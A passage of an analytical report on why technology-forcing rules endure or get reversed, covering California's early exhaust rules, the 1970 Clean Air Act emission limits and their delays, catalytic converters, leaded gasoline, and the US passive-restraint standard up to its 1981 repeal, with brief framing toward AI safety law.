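# Why Technology-Forcing Rules Last or Get Reversed, and What This Means for AI Safety Law

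## What technology-forcing rules are and why their survival is uncertain

A technology-forcing rule requires more than an industry can do, or can do affordably, when lawmakers adopt it, so firms must develop the means to comply by a fixed date. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) describe the purpose as making firms bear the cost of harm, such as smog, that the price of their products leaves out. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within five to six years and brought the catalytic converter into ordinary cars. Governments have since written similar rules for refrigerants, power plants and electric vehicles. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) resemble them, because they require assessments and safeguards whose technical standards are still being prepared.

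Many of these rules did not survive in their original form. A rule is durable to the extent that it keeps its legal force and practical effect through amendments and changes of government. Carlson and Burtraw, in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, argue that climate policy has to outlast the coalition that adopted it and adapt to new information about technology and cost. These aims conflict because any provision for adjusting a rule also gives its opponents a way to weaken it.

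### California's change of approach in the 1960s

California began with the opposite approach, a technology-following rule, which takes effect only after someone has demonstrated working technology at an acceptable cost. In the early 1960s, the state would not require exhaust controls on new cars until its regulators had certified two devices. They wanted two so that the first inventor would not get a monopoly. According to *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009), the certification rule gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress, because certification would trigger the requirement.

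In March 1964 the major carmakers told California that they could not meet its exhaust standard before 1967. Three months later regulators certified four exhaust-control devices, all from outside the car industry. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* lists the developers, among them the chemical companies W. R. Grace and American Cyanamid. A record in the files of the California Air Resources Board shows that one pair of companies had applied for approval in February 1961. Certification made controls compulsory for 1966 models. In August 1964 the carmakers announced that they could meet the standard on those models after all, by modifying their engines. They used none of the four devices, and many of the independent developers left the field.

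In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution controls. A settlement that October barred the companies from exchanging unpublished technical information on such controls and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards.

The two-device trigger delivered controls a year earlier than the carmakers had said was possible. But it did lasting harm to the outside inventors, who had supplied the evidence of feasibility, sold nothing, and had little reason to do it again. Miller and Solomon, who worked for an association of northeastern states' air agencies, treat the episode as proof that technology-following had failed, which slightly overstates the case. Federal policy had followed the same method. John Gardner, the cabinet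 secretary responsible for air pollution, told Congress in 1967 that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". California and then Congress switched to setting the standard first.

### The forms a rule can take

A performance standard sets a required result, such as grams of pollutant per mile, and lets the firm choose the method. A technology standard names the device or technique the firm must use. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that either can be technology-forcing, because regulators can choose a performance level that firms cannot yet reach or a device that engineers have not finished developing. In practice, a performance standard can work like a technology standard, because regulators often base the required level on a prototype, and then perhaps only that technology will meet it.

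A sales mandate requires a set share of a manufacturer's sales to be a given kind of product. California's 1990 program required zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs), which have no tailpipe emissions, to eventually make up 10% of large carmakers' sales in the state. Miller and Solomon call this perhaps the most extreme case of technology forcing. Meeting such a mandate takes more than an invention, because customers have to want the car and have somewhere to charge it. Readiness therefore depends on the supply chain, infrastructure, buyers and measurement methods as well as the technology.

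US courts accepted early that a law may require what is not yet feasible. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, cites *Union Electric v. EPA*, a 1976 case about power plants. The Supreme Court held that states could set emission limits that no available technology could meet, where clean air required it. A technology-forcing rule is thus fairly safe from the objection that compliance is impossible, but much more vulnerable to later decisions by the government that adopted it or by the next one.

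### What "reversed" can mean

People say a government has reversed a rule when it has done any of four different things: repealed the legal duty, kept the duty but postponed the deadline, weakened the target with or without changing the deadline, or left the rule in place but unenforced. A rule may go unenforced, for instance, because the legislature has cut the fine to zero or the agency has no means of detecting violations.

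One law can have several of these outcomes. In 1977 Congress gave carmakers until 1980 to make the 90% cut in hydrocarbons and until 1981 to make the cut in carbon monoxide. For nitrogen oxides it moved the deadline to 1981 and also loosened the limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, as Lee and colleagues record. Engineers therefore had more time to meet the same limits for the first two pollutants, but an easier limit to meet for nitrogen oxides. Counting all three limits as "reversed", or all three as "kept", would hide that difference.

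Lost enforcement is the hardest of the four to see from outside. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, studied three German carmakers that colluded to make their emission controls less effective. Breaking the rules together substantially lowered the penalties they could expect. The added pollution caused an estimated net loss to society of between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion. Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2026), in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*, model cheating as an option alongside investment. In their model, a firm decides how much to spend on cleaner technology, learns whether the research worked, and then may switch on a cheating device.

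### Preemption and California's waiver

American vehicle rules are also vulnerable because power over them is divided between the federal government and the states. The Clean Air Act generally preempts (overrides) state emission standards for new vehicles, but Section 209(b) makes an exception for any state that had adopted its own standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant such a state a waiver of preemption unless it finds that the state was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they conflict with the Act's own requirements, which include enough time to develop the technology. *A Closer Look at Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (2008) describes the result as a "proving ground", where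 California tries standards and the EPA has often adopted them nationally later.

Other states may not write their own standards, but Section 177 lets them adopt California's if the standards are identical and carmakers get at least two years' notice. Thirteen states followed California's standards when the first Trump administration withdrew a waiver in 2019, according to Cornell Policy Review's *Government Predictability as an Impetus for Corporate Profit and Sustainability*. This arrangement extends California's rules to a much larger market, but it also means that a single federal decision on a waiver can undo a rule in all of those states at once.

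### The regulator's commitment problem

Carmakers must invest years before a deadline to meet it, but no government can guarantee that its successors will keep the deadline. Economists call this a commitment problem, and a short calculation shows its effect.

Suppose that a firm must spend an amount I to prepare for a rule. If the rule holds, an unprepared firm loses F in fines, lost sales and emergency measures. If the government drops or postpones the rule, the unprepared firm loses nothing. Let p be the probability, in the firm's judgment, that the rule will hold. Waiting costs pF on average, and preparing costs I whatever happens. The firm prepares only if

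pF > I, or equivalently p > I/F.

With an investment of I = $400 million and a penalty of F = $1 billion, the threshold is p = 0.4. A firm that puts the rule's chance of survival at 60% has an expected loss of $600 million if it doesn't invest, so it invests. At 30%, the expected loss is $300 million, so the firm waits, even though the technology and the penalty are the same. This calculation applies to a risk-neutral firm whose investment is worthless if the rule falls. A firm that could still sell the cleaner product in another country would invest at a lower p.

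Firms subject to the same law can estimate p differently. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls after 1970. Chrysler may not have, because it doubted that regulators would enforce the Act. *Regulator credibility* quotes a 2008 book that cites Gerard and Lave (2005) for this suggestion about Chrysler.

So far p has been fixed, but it depends on what the firms do. Suppose the rule has a 20% chance of holding if no firm is ready, because enforcement would then stop most new car sales, and a 90% chance if nearly all are ready. A firm that expects the others to wait has an expected loss of $200 million from waiting, less than the $400 million cost of preparing, so it waits too. If every firm does this, none is ready at the deadline, and postponing the rule seems reasonable. A firm that expects the others to prepare has an expected loss of $900 million from waiting, so it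 invests. Either expectation comes true if the whole industry shares it. An official who saw only that no firm was ready could easily conclude that the technology had not been feasible.

One prepared firm can lead the others to invest. If a single compliant car on the market raises the chance of enforcement to 70%, each of the other firms faces an expected loss of $700 million from waiting and has good reason to invest. But the first firm has less reason to, because it spends $400 million when waiting with the others would have cost it $200 million on average. Going first pays off only if the firm's advantage over unready rivals, should the rule hold, is worth more than about $286 million (0.7 × $286 million ≈ $200 million). If rivals can copy its work at once, that advantage disappears.

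American carmakers had criticized California's ultra-low-emission vehicle (ULEV) standard for gasoline cars as unrealistically expensive. In 1995 Honda announced an engine that met it at reasonable cost. A Ford spokesperson responded that "probably all manufacturers have some vehicles that meet the ULEV levels", as Miller and Solomon recount. In 1964 independent device makers, working outside the car industry, had similarly shown that a standard could be met. If the carmakers colluded, as the Justice Department alleged, the effect would have been to stop any of them from showing this themselves.

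### What the formal models add

*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) presents the model closest to this calculation. In the model, an agency always wants to enforce the standard, and the firm does not know whether the president is strong enough to overrule the agency and grant relief. In Kleit's numerical examples, the firm complies only if it thinks the probability of a strong president is below a threshold, which is at most 0.545. The threshold falls to between 0.15 and 0.20 when the government cares least about the future, as it might just before an election.

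Two of Kleit's results bear on how to write a rule. First, a firm that decides not to comply will miss the standard by a wide margin, since even a strong president would enforce it after a near miss. Second, harsher consequences do not reliably help. When Kleit made last-minute compliance six times as expensive, the ceiling fell from 0.545 to 0.426, because enforcement then hurt the government more as well as the firm. In the terms used above, raising F lowers the threshold I/F but may lower p too. Kleit had in mind a real case, in which carmakers petitioned for relief from fuel economy standards in 1984 and 1985 and the government granted it only as the model years began, too late for any new engineering.

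Firms may also invest less in innovation because they expect good results to bring a stricter rule, which economists call the ratchet effect. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modeled an industry that knows more than the regulator about what it could invent. According to Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Yao showed that such an industry will underinvest if its firms decide jointly and the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance.

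In Puller's example, commitment mattered much less when firms competed. With a single firm and no commitment, innovation fell to zero and regulation achieved 83% of the possible gain in welfare, compared with 98% with commitment. With two competing firms, regulation achieved 99% without commitment and 100% with it. A firm that holds back risks letting its rival innovate, win a stricter standard and raise everyone else's costs. Puller illustrates this with DuPont, which spent more than $400 million on substitutes for ozone-destroying refrigerants and then supported international limits on the old ones. The effect depends on the innovator keeping its lead. When 80% of one firm's technology leaked to the other, both stopped innovating. Puller cautions that the results are sensitive to the chosen equations, so the percentages do not carry over to any actual industry. The direction of the effect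 is more useful, and it fits a separate model described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020). In that model, regulators are more likely to tighten a standard when more firms can meet it, which can motivate development.

Other researchers use models to look for a legal design that would remove the problem. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, model firms that refuse to invest in order to force the regulator to void the rule. They find that an emissions tax may not overcome this, but tradeable permits can, even if no firm trades any. Permits let an unready firm comply by paying a ready one, so the government need not choose between closing a factory and giving up the rule. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*,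 argue that a deadline that depends on the industry's readiness rewards delay, while one that ignores readiness tempts the government to revise it when the time comes. For a single domestic firm, they propose a threat of regulation that stays uncertain and eases as the firm makes progress. They warn that governments which "care too much too openly about domestic competitiveness are taken hostage".

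Politics has made p harder to estimate since these economists wrote. Schmalensee and Stavins (2018), in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act*, note that the 1970 Act passed with strong bipartisan support and that polarization has since made it impossible to amend. Agencies still change the standards, but a new president's appointees can redo those decisions. A carmaker planning a model five years ahead therefore has to predict the result of at least one presidential election.

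Strategic delay may not explain a particular retreat, since some targets are too ambitious. An industry that could not comply looks much like one that chose not to, so telling them apart takes evidence of what firms could do at the time, such as a competitor's working product or a company's own test results.

### How the cases were chosen

The vehicle rules in the following sections date from 1970 to 2026 and come from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and China. Governments kept some of them and delayed, weakened or repealed others, and all of them left enough of a public record to trace the reasons. The AI laws have all already met pressure for delay or preemption. These cases are not a random sample, and conflict is probably overrepresented because disputed rules attract more hearings, lawsuits and scholarship than rules that industry met quietly. Several of the American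 cases also involve the same statute, agency and few companies, so they are not independent tests. The share of these rules that survived therefore does not show how likely technology-forcing rules are to survive in general.

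## The 1970 US car emission limits: postponed for years, then largely met

The 1970 Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 levels from the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 levels from the 1976 model year. Hydrocarbons in exhaust are mostly unburned fuel, and carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns without enough oxygen. Nitrogen oxides form in the heat of the engine and react with hydrocarbons in sunlight to make smog. The EPA converted these percentages into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Each car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles.

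In 1970, no carmaker had a production car that could meet the limits. The companies had met earlier standards by adjusting their engines. Inventors had built catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine, but almost all gasoline contained lead, which ruined the converters.

### Why Congress set the numbers itself

Under a 1967 law, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare had based vehicle standards on what was technically and economically feasible. Greco (1971), in *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970*, reports that the Senate Committee on Public Works considered the limits too important to public health to leave to an agency. Congress therefore based its limits on the air quality needed to protect health. A department report of June 1970 put the safe level of carbon monoxide at 9 parts per million over eight hours, and Chicago had recorded 44. The department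 had already proposed similar vehicle limits for 1980, so Congress mainly brought the date forward by five years.

The Senate subcommittee held no hearings specifically on whether carmakers could comply in time. Robert Griffin of Michigan, the only senator to oppose the provision, called it "economic roulette" with millions of jobs. The subcommittee's chairman, Edmund Muskie, replied that he would rather play Russian roulette with the carmakers than with the people breathing city air. The Act passed with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate, according to Schmalensee and Stavins.

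The EPA could not revise the limits because they were part of the statute. It could postpone each deadline only once, by one year, and any longer delay needed a new act of Congress.

### The suspension clause and the EPA's refusal

A carmaker that wanted the extra year had to apply for it, and the EPA's administrator had 60 days to decide. He could agree only if he found that all four of these conditions held:

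- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The carmakers had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
- A continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

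The clause also gave the EPA a reason to find out what the industry could do. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technology assessments and hearings the agency conducted between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant suspensions.

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in the spring of 1972. The EPA subpoenaed eight other carmakers and the makers of control devices, and collected results from 500 test vehicles. According to a later federal appeals court ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), only one vehicle had met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had run for 50,000 miles. EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus still refused all five applications in May 1972. He reasoned that the applicants had not proved the technology unavailable, because their own data, once adjusted,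 suggested that they could comply.

For Ford and Chrysler, the EPA made its prediction with this formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended heavily on the deterioration factor, which allows for wear. Chrysler's test car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA calculated a factor below 1, as if the controls would improve with age, so the car passed the 0.41-gram limit. One reason for the low factor was an assumption that owners would replace the converter once. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5, which would have put the same car at about 0.68 grams, well over the limit.

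General Motors had done little testing of the type of converter that the EPA thought best. So the agency calculated how clean a General Motors car's untreated exhaust would be after passing through a converter that had been run mostly on Fords.

### How the court weighed the two possible mistakes

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges rejected the carmakers' argument that only existing technology counted as available, and accepted that the agency could predict what progress would be made by the deadline. But they held that the EPA had to show that its prediction method was reliable, because the only actual test results contradicted its prediction. The agency had not explained its assumptions well enough or estimated its margin of error.

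The judges also compared the harm the EPA would cause by wrongly refusing a suspension with the harm it would cause by wrongly granting one. A needless suspension would cause another year of avoidable pollution. The Academy expected the extra pollution to be small, because the 1974 standards already required cuts of 80% in hydrocarbons and 69% in carbon monoxide compared with uncontrolled cars. A mistaken refusal could leave carmakers unable to sell enough new cars, and about one in seven American jobs depended on the industry.

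George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearings that if the agency refused a suspension and nobody could comply, it could still relax the standard later. If it granted a suspension that proved unnecessary, companies would already have relied on it and the year would be lost. The court answered that late relief would punish whichever company had prepared. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed in 1974, the government would probably loosen the limits to a level General Motors could reach, and Ford would be left selling cars that performed worse because they were cleaner. The judges added that the EPA would "undoubtedly" never use its theoretical power to shut the industry down. The court had now publicly confirmed the commitment problem, which was that the ultimate penalty was not credible.

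The comparison can be written as a threshold. Let q be the probability that carmakers can comply, R the cost of a wrong refusal and S the cost of a wrong suspension. Refusing is the better choice only if

(1 − q)R < qS, or equivalently q > R/(R + S).

If wrongly refusing a suspension does four times as much harm as wrongly granting one, the EPA should refuse only when it is more than 80% sure that carmakers can comply. The court gave no such figures, but it found that a wrong refusal would do more harm than a wrong suspension, which puts the threshold above 50%. Its reasoning is weakest on the harm from a wrong suspension, where the judges counted mostly the pollution from one extra year and treated the damage to the rule's authority as a "symbolic compromise". They insisted that their reasoning gave no support to further suspensions, but more delays followed.

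Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought that judges should not assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let opponents challenge its methods before it decided.

### Interim limits and further delays, 1973 to 1977

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on April 11, 1973, with conditions. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces his reasoning. He thought converters could work but feared carmakers would face shortages and assembly defects if they put them on every model at once. He therefore set national limits for 1975 that most models could meet without converters, and stricter limits for California, where all new passenger cars would need them. California accounted for about 10% of US sales. Ford and General Motors had proposed starting there,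 and Ruckelshaus said he was holding them to that proposal.

The California limits were 0.9 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 9.0 for carbon monoxide and 2.0 for nitrogen oxides. The state had asked for a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but Ruckelshaus refused the waiver and imposed the stricter federal limit to make sure that carmakers would need converters. His decision postponed the full standard but kept a market for the converters it required.

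The companies still objected. Henry Ford II promised to look for "administrative, legislative and legal recourse", as Time reported, and the next four years brought delays by both the agency and Congress:

- In July 1973 the EPA postponed the nitrogen oxide limit from 1976 to 1977.
- In June 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977 and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978.
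- In March 1975 the EPA postponed the first two limits again, to 1978, after tests suggested that converters emitted sulfuric acid.
- In August 1977, with 1978 models about to go on sale, Congress rewrote the timetable. The Senate passed the amendments by voice vote and the House by 273 to 109.

The table compares the original and final requirements, in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car | Limit under the 1970 Act | National interim limit for 1975 | Limit under the 1977 amendments |
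|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 from 1975 | 1.5 | 0.41 from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 from 1975 | 15 | 3.4 from 1981, with waivers possible |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 from 1976 | 3.1 | 1.0 from 1981 |

The original hydrocarbon limit thus took effect five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit six years late, or eight for models that received a waiver. The 1977 law kept the 0.4-gram limit for nitrogen oxides only as a research objective, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Congress tightened the Act again in 1990, and 0.4 grams became the standard for new cars from 1994, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). That was 18 years after the original deadline.

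### How the catalytic converter met the limits

The first converters, on 1975 models, were oxidation catalysts. Exhaust flowed over a ceramic honeycomb or a bed of pellets coated with platinum and palladium. The metals let carbon monoxide burn to carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons to carbon dioxide and water, at much lower temperatures than they would otherwise need. A pump often added air to supply the oxygen. Almost all carmakers adopted these converters in 1975, although Ruckelshaus had set the national limits so that most models could do without them. A converter let engineers tune the engine for fuel economy and clean up the exhaust afterwards.

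Oxidation does not remove nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen. The three-way converter added rhodium, which helps nitrogen oxides transfer their oxygen to carbon monoxide, leaving harmless nitrogen. The converter removes all three pollutants well only if the engine burns almost exactly 14.7 parts of air to one part of gasoline by weight. Too much air leaves nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and too little leaves carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust therefore sends readings to an electronic controller, which keeps correcting the mixture.

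Volvo sold cars with this system in California from the 1977 model year, and most carmakers adopted it for 1981. By the end of the 1970s, some production cars using it could meet even the original 0.4-gram limit. This weakened the technical case for relaxing that limit before the looser one took effect, although success on a few models did not prove that every manufacturer could meet it across its range. Johnson traces the computerization of the car partly to these controls, a result nobody had foreseen in 1970.

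### Unleaded gasoline and the firms that gained from the rule

Refiners added lead to gasoline to prevent engine knock. Lead from the exhaust coats the metal surface inside a converter and stops the reactions, so a few tanks of leaded fuel could ruin the converter. In December 1972 the EPA required gasoline with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon to be generally available by July 1974. Cars with converters had to use this gasoline.

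The emission limits gave suppliers a large market. Engelhard and Universal Oil Products made catalysts, and Corning made the ceramic honeycomb. They needed demand from the whole country, and Universal Oil Products told the EPA that a converter for California alone would cost three or four times as much per unit. This is policy feedback, in which a rule creates supporters or opponents who then affect its survival. The converter makers' trade association, MECA, still defends the program, and its *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* calls it "a resounding success". Such praise is good evidence that the suppliers had an interest in the program, but weak evidence that they influenced its survival, since Congress repeatedly delayed the limits while the suppliers were building their factories.

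The EPA had also begun to reduce lead in the remaining leaded gasoline, to protect health. A divided D.C. Circuit upheld this program in 1976. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration put the lead limits on its list of regulations to reconsider, and small refiners asked for relief. In February 1982 the EPA proposed relaxing or abolishing the limits. But a national health survey had found that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in gasoline lead. Doctors and environmental groups pressed this evidence at the hearings, and in October 1982 the agency instead tightened the rules for small refiners and set a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline. In 1985 it lowered the limit to 0.1 grams, effective in January 1986. Refiners could also comply by buying lead credits from one another. Congress banned leaded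 gasoline for road vehicles starting in 1996.

By 1982 unleaded fuel already made up about half of gasoline sales, because new cars with converters needed it. Refiners therefore had less to lose from a strict lead limit than a decade earlier. The health data probably did more than the converters to change the EPA's mind, but the converters had made the stricter rule cheaper to adopt. According to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), the air in Los Angeles held 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does now, and today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970.

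### Did the rule cause the innovation?

*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) studies how the 1970 Act led to advanced emission controls. As Lee and colleagues summarize it in their comparison with airbags, the paper argues that the Act succeeded because carmakers took the EPA's deadlines more seriously. They did so because the EPA depended on Congress for long delays, while the airbag regulator could postpone its own deadlines. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a "black box", because a converter or an airbag could be ready to sell before carmakers and suppliers had solved the problems of making it work in every car. The argument also needs qualifying because the EPA itself granted three suspensions between 1973 and 1975.

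Lee and colleagues tested the effect statistically in their patent study. They searched US patent records by keyword and class, read the abstracts, and found 2,098 patents on car emission controls that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade to below 50 a year, and rose again from the late 1980s. The researchers measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of control devices per car, then tested whether patenting followed changes in that cost, allowing for the total number of automotive patents.

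Higher costs were associated with more patents in the two periods when Congress had just tightened the law, and the relationship was statistically significant in both. The coefficient was 0.061 for 1970 to 1973, which in this kind of model means about 6% more patents for each one-unit rise in cost. It was 0.003 for 1990 to 1993 and slightly negative for 1978 to 1981, after Congress had granted more time. Both carmakers and suppliers responded, and suppliers held somewhat more of the patents.

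The timing fits the claim that strict limits caused the research, and the drop after the mid-1970s makes a general rise in car technology an unlikely explanation. The size of the early coefficient is less reliable because the cost figures were the same for every firm and the researchers assumed they stayed flat from 1970 to 1972, which leaves very little variation from which to estimate an effect. Patent counts also give a minor improvement the same weight as the three-way converter.

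The same study tested whether the law made American firms more innovative than foreign ones. After the researchers allowed for foreign patenting, the coefficient for six large US firms in the early period fell from 0.040 to 0.025 and was only weakly significant. The effect disappeared in the 1990s, and the researchers call these results partial support for the hypothesis.

Critics objected mainly to the rule's cost. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the limits "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Production continued, but the EPA later estimated that meeting the 90% cuts added about $746 to the cost of a car. Higher prices also gave owners a reason to keep older, dirtier cars, which the Act did not cover. Schmalensee and Stavins regard this as a general flaw of strict rules that apply only to new sources of pollution. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether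 emission research had displaced other projects, so the patent counts do not show a net gain in innovation.

Another objection, based on Japanese carmakers' progress, is that the limits may have demanded less of a breakthrough than Detroit claimed. In *I Think I Can’t, I Think I Can’t…*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader pointed out that Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, had "easily met the 1975 standards" in EPA tests. Honda's engine, which had no converter, lit a small pocket of rich fuel mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder, so less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel reached the exhaust. In 1973 Honda fitted the system to a full-size Chevrolet Impala, which also met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in an EPA test.

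These results undercut the claim that compliance was impossible, but they do not show that the whole industry could have complied by 1975. Ruckelshaus acknowledged that some alternative engines could meet the limits, but he found that nobody at the 1973 hearings seriously thought carmakers could satisfy basic demand without building about as many conventional engines as they already did. Retooling to replace those engines would have taken longer than the deadline allowed. Honda and Toyo Kogyo sold a large share of their American cars in California, so they were responding to the same regulations as Detroit's carmakers.

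## Airbags and automatic seat belts: a US safety rule repealed and restored

American carmakers were also fighting a technology-forcing safety rule while they resisted the 1970 emission limits. A 1966 law had set up the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and required it to write standards for new cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. Lee and colleagues regard the emission and safety programs as close to an ideal natural experiment, because the same companies faced two new regulators at the same time, with very different results. But the rules also affected drivers differently, since few drivers noticed a catalytic converter, while a seat belt protects only people who put it on.

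Standard 208, issued in 1967, required only that carmakers install seat belts. Most people didn't wear them (by the early 1970s, about 20% to 30% wore lap belts and 1% to 5% wore lap and shoulder belts together), so in 1969 the government proposed requiring passive restraints, which protect people without any action by them. These could be airbags, which inflate and deflate within half a second when a sensor detects a crash, or automatic seat belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the occupant. The final rule of November 1970 set a deadline of July 1, 1973 for front seats and a year later for all seats. NHTSA later postponed the deadline for full passive protection to August 1975 and allowed other options in the meantime.

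### How a crash-test dummy undid the deadline

The rule was a performance standard. Carmakers had to crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour, and instruments in a dummy had to record forces below set limits. Chrysler, Ford and others sued, arguing that the law did not let NHTSA require technology that was not ready to install. Judge Peck (1972) rejected that argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, noting that General Motors had announced plans to put passive protection in all its 1975 cars.

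The carmakers won instead on their objection to the test dummy. NHTSA had borrowed its specifications from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose subcommittee said they were suitable only as a guide. The specifications allowed the neck to be stiff or flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and were similarly loose about the chest and head. Two dummies could both meet them and give different readings in identical crashes, so a car might pass the carmaker's test and fail the government's. NHTSA promised to overlook failures caused by differences between dummies, but the court objected that officials would then be judging compliance by opinion. Peck held that the agency's power to make carmakers invent a safety device did not extend to making them invent the instrument for testing it. He ordered NHTSA to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a better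 dummy.

Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought the law required a measurable standard, not a finished test instrument, and warned that the ruling would postpone a promising safety device indefinitely. The majority was reasonably concerned that carmakers would face penalties under a test that nobody could reliably repeat. Still, the court had accepted that the agency could force the technology, and the rule lost its deadline because of a defect in measurement. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson in a letter that its main work on the standard was now on the test dummy.

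### The starter interlock and the public's reaction

As a side effect, the ruling left only one option in force for cars built from August 1973, as Peck (1973) confirmed in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. That option was seat belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Ford and other carmakers had asked for the interlock as an alternative to early passive restraints. According to the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, NHTSA had opposed it and added it only after President Nixon met Ford officials.

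Drivers had silenced earlier reminder systems by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it, as the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains, so engineers designed the interlock to prevent this. The interlock raised belt use, according to the Marist Poll, but many drivers felt controlled. Congress received many angry letters, and the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. The *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* became law that October, 14 months after the requirement took effect. The law also banned warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. Safety advocates had estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year.

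Carmakers, by comparison, needed seven years to get Congress to loosen any of the 1970 emission limits. The interlock bothered millions of voters every time they started their cars, while only people who crashed could see its benefit. It also had almost no defenders, because the agency had not wanted it and the carmakers had mainly wanted to put off airbags. A rule that annoys users can therefore be reversed faster than one that burdens only manufacturers, although the lack of defenders makes the interlock an extreme case.

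The anger also damaged the passive restraint rule, which would have required nothing of drivers. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported that the committee drafting the ban also had to decide whether the government could require airbags at all. Congress settled on letting its two houses veto any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts. In December 1976, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. He proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars.

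### The 1977 mandate and the 1981 repeal

Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial was unnecessary. In 1977 he required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Congress did not veto the standard, but its 1978 and 1979 spending laws barred NHTSA from using the money to enforce it. The ban was mostly a warning, since the deadlines were still years away.

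Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to relieve the struggling car industry of regulation, and NHTSA repealed the requirement that October. The agency still believed that airbags worked. But it had expected carmakers to install airbags in 60% of cars, and carmakers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99%. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, so it could not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

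The detachable belt resulted partly from the interlock ban. In April 1974 NHTSA had approved an automatic belt with an ordinary latch, provided that an interlock and a buzzer discouraged people from unfastening it. When Congress banned those devices, the agency dropped the condition and kept accepting the belt. Carmakers could then comply with equipment that drivers could permanently disable, and NHTSA cited that weakness as a reason to repeal the whole rule.

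The insurer State Farm and an association of insurance companies sued to restore the rule. They had an interest in it because insurers pay for injuries.

### What State Farm requires and what it allows

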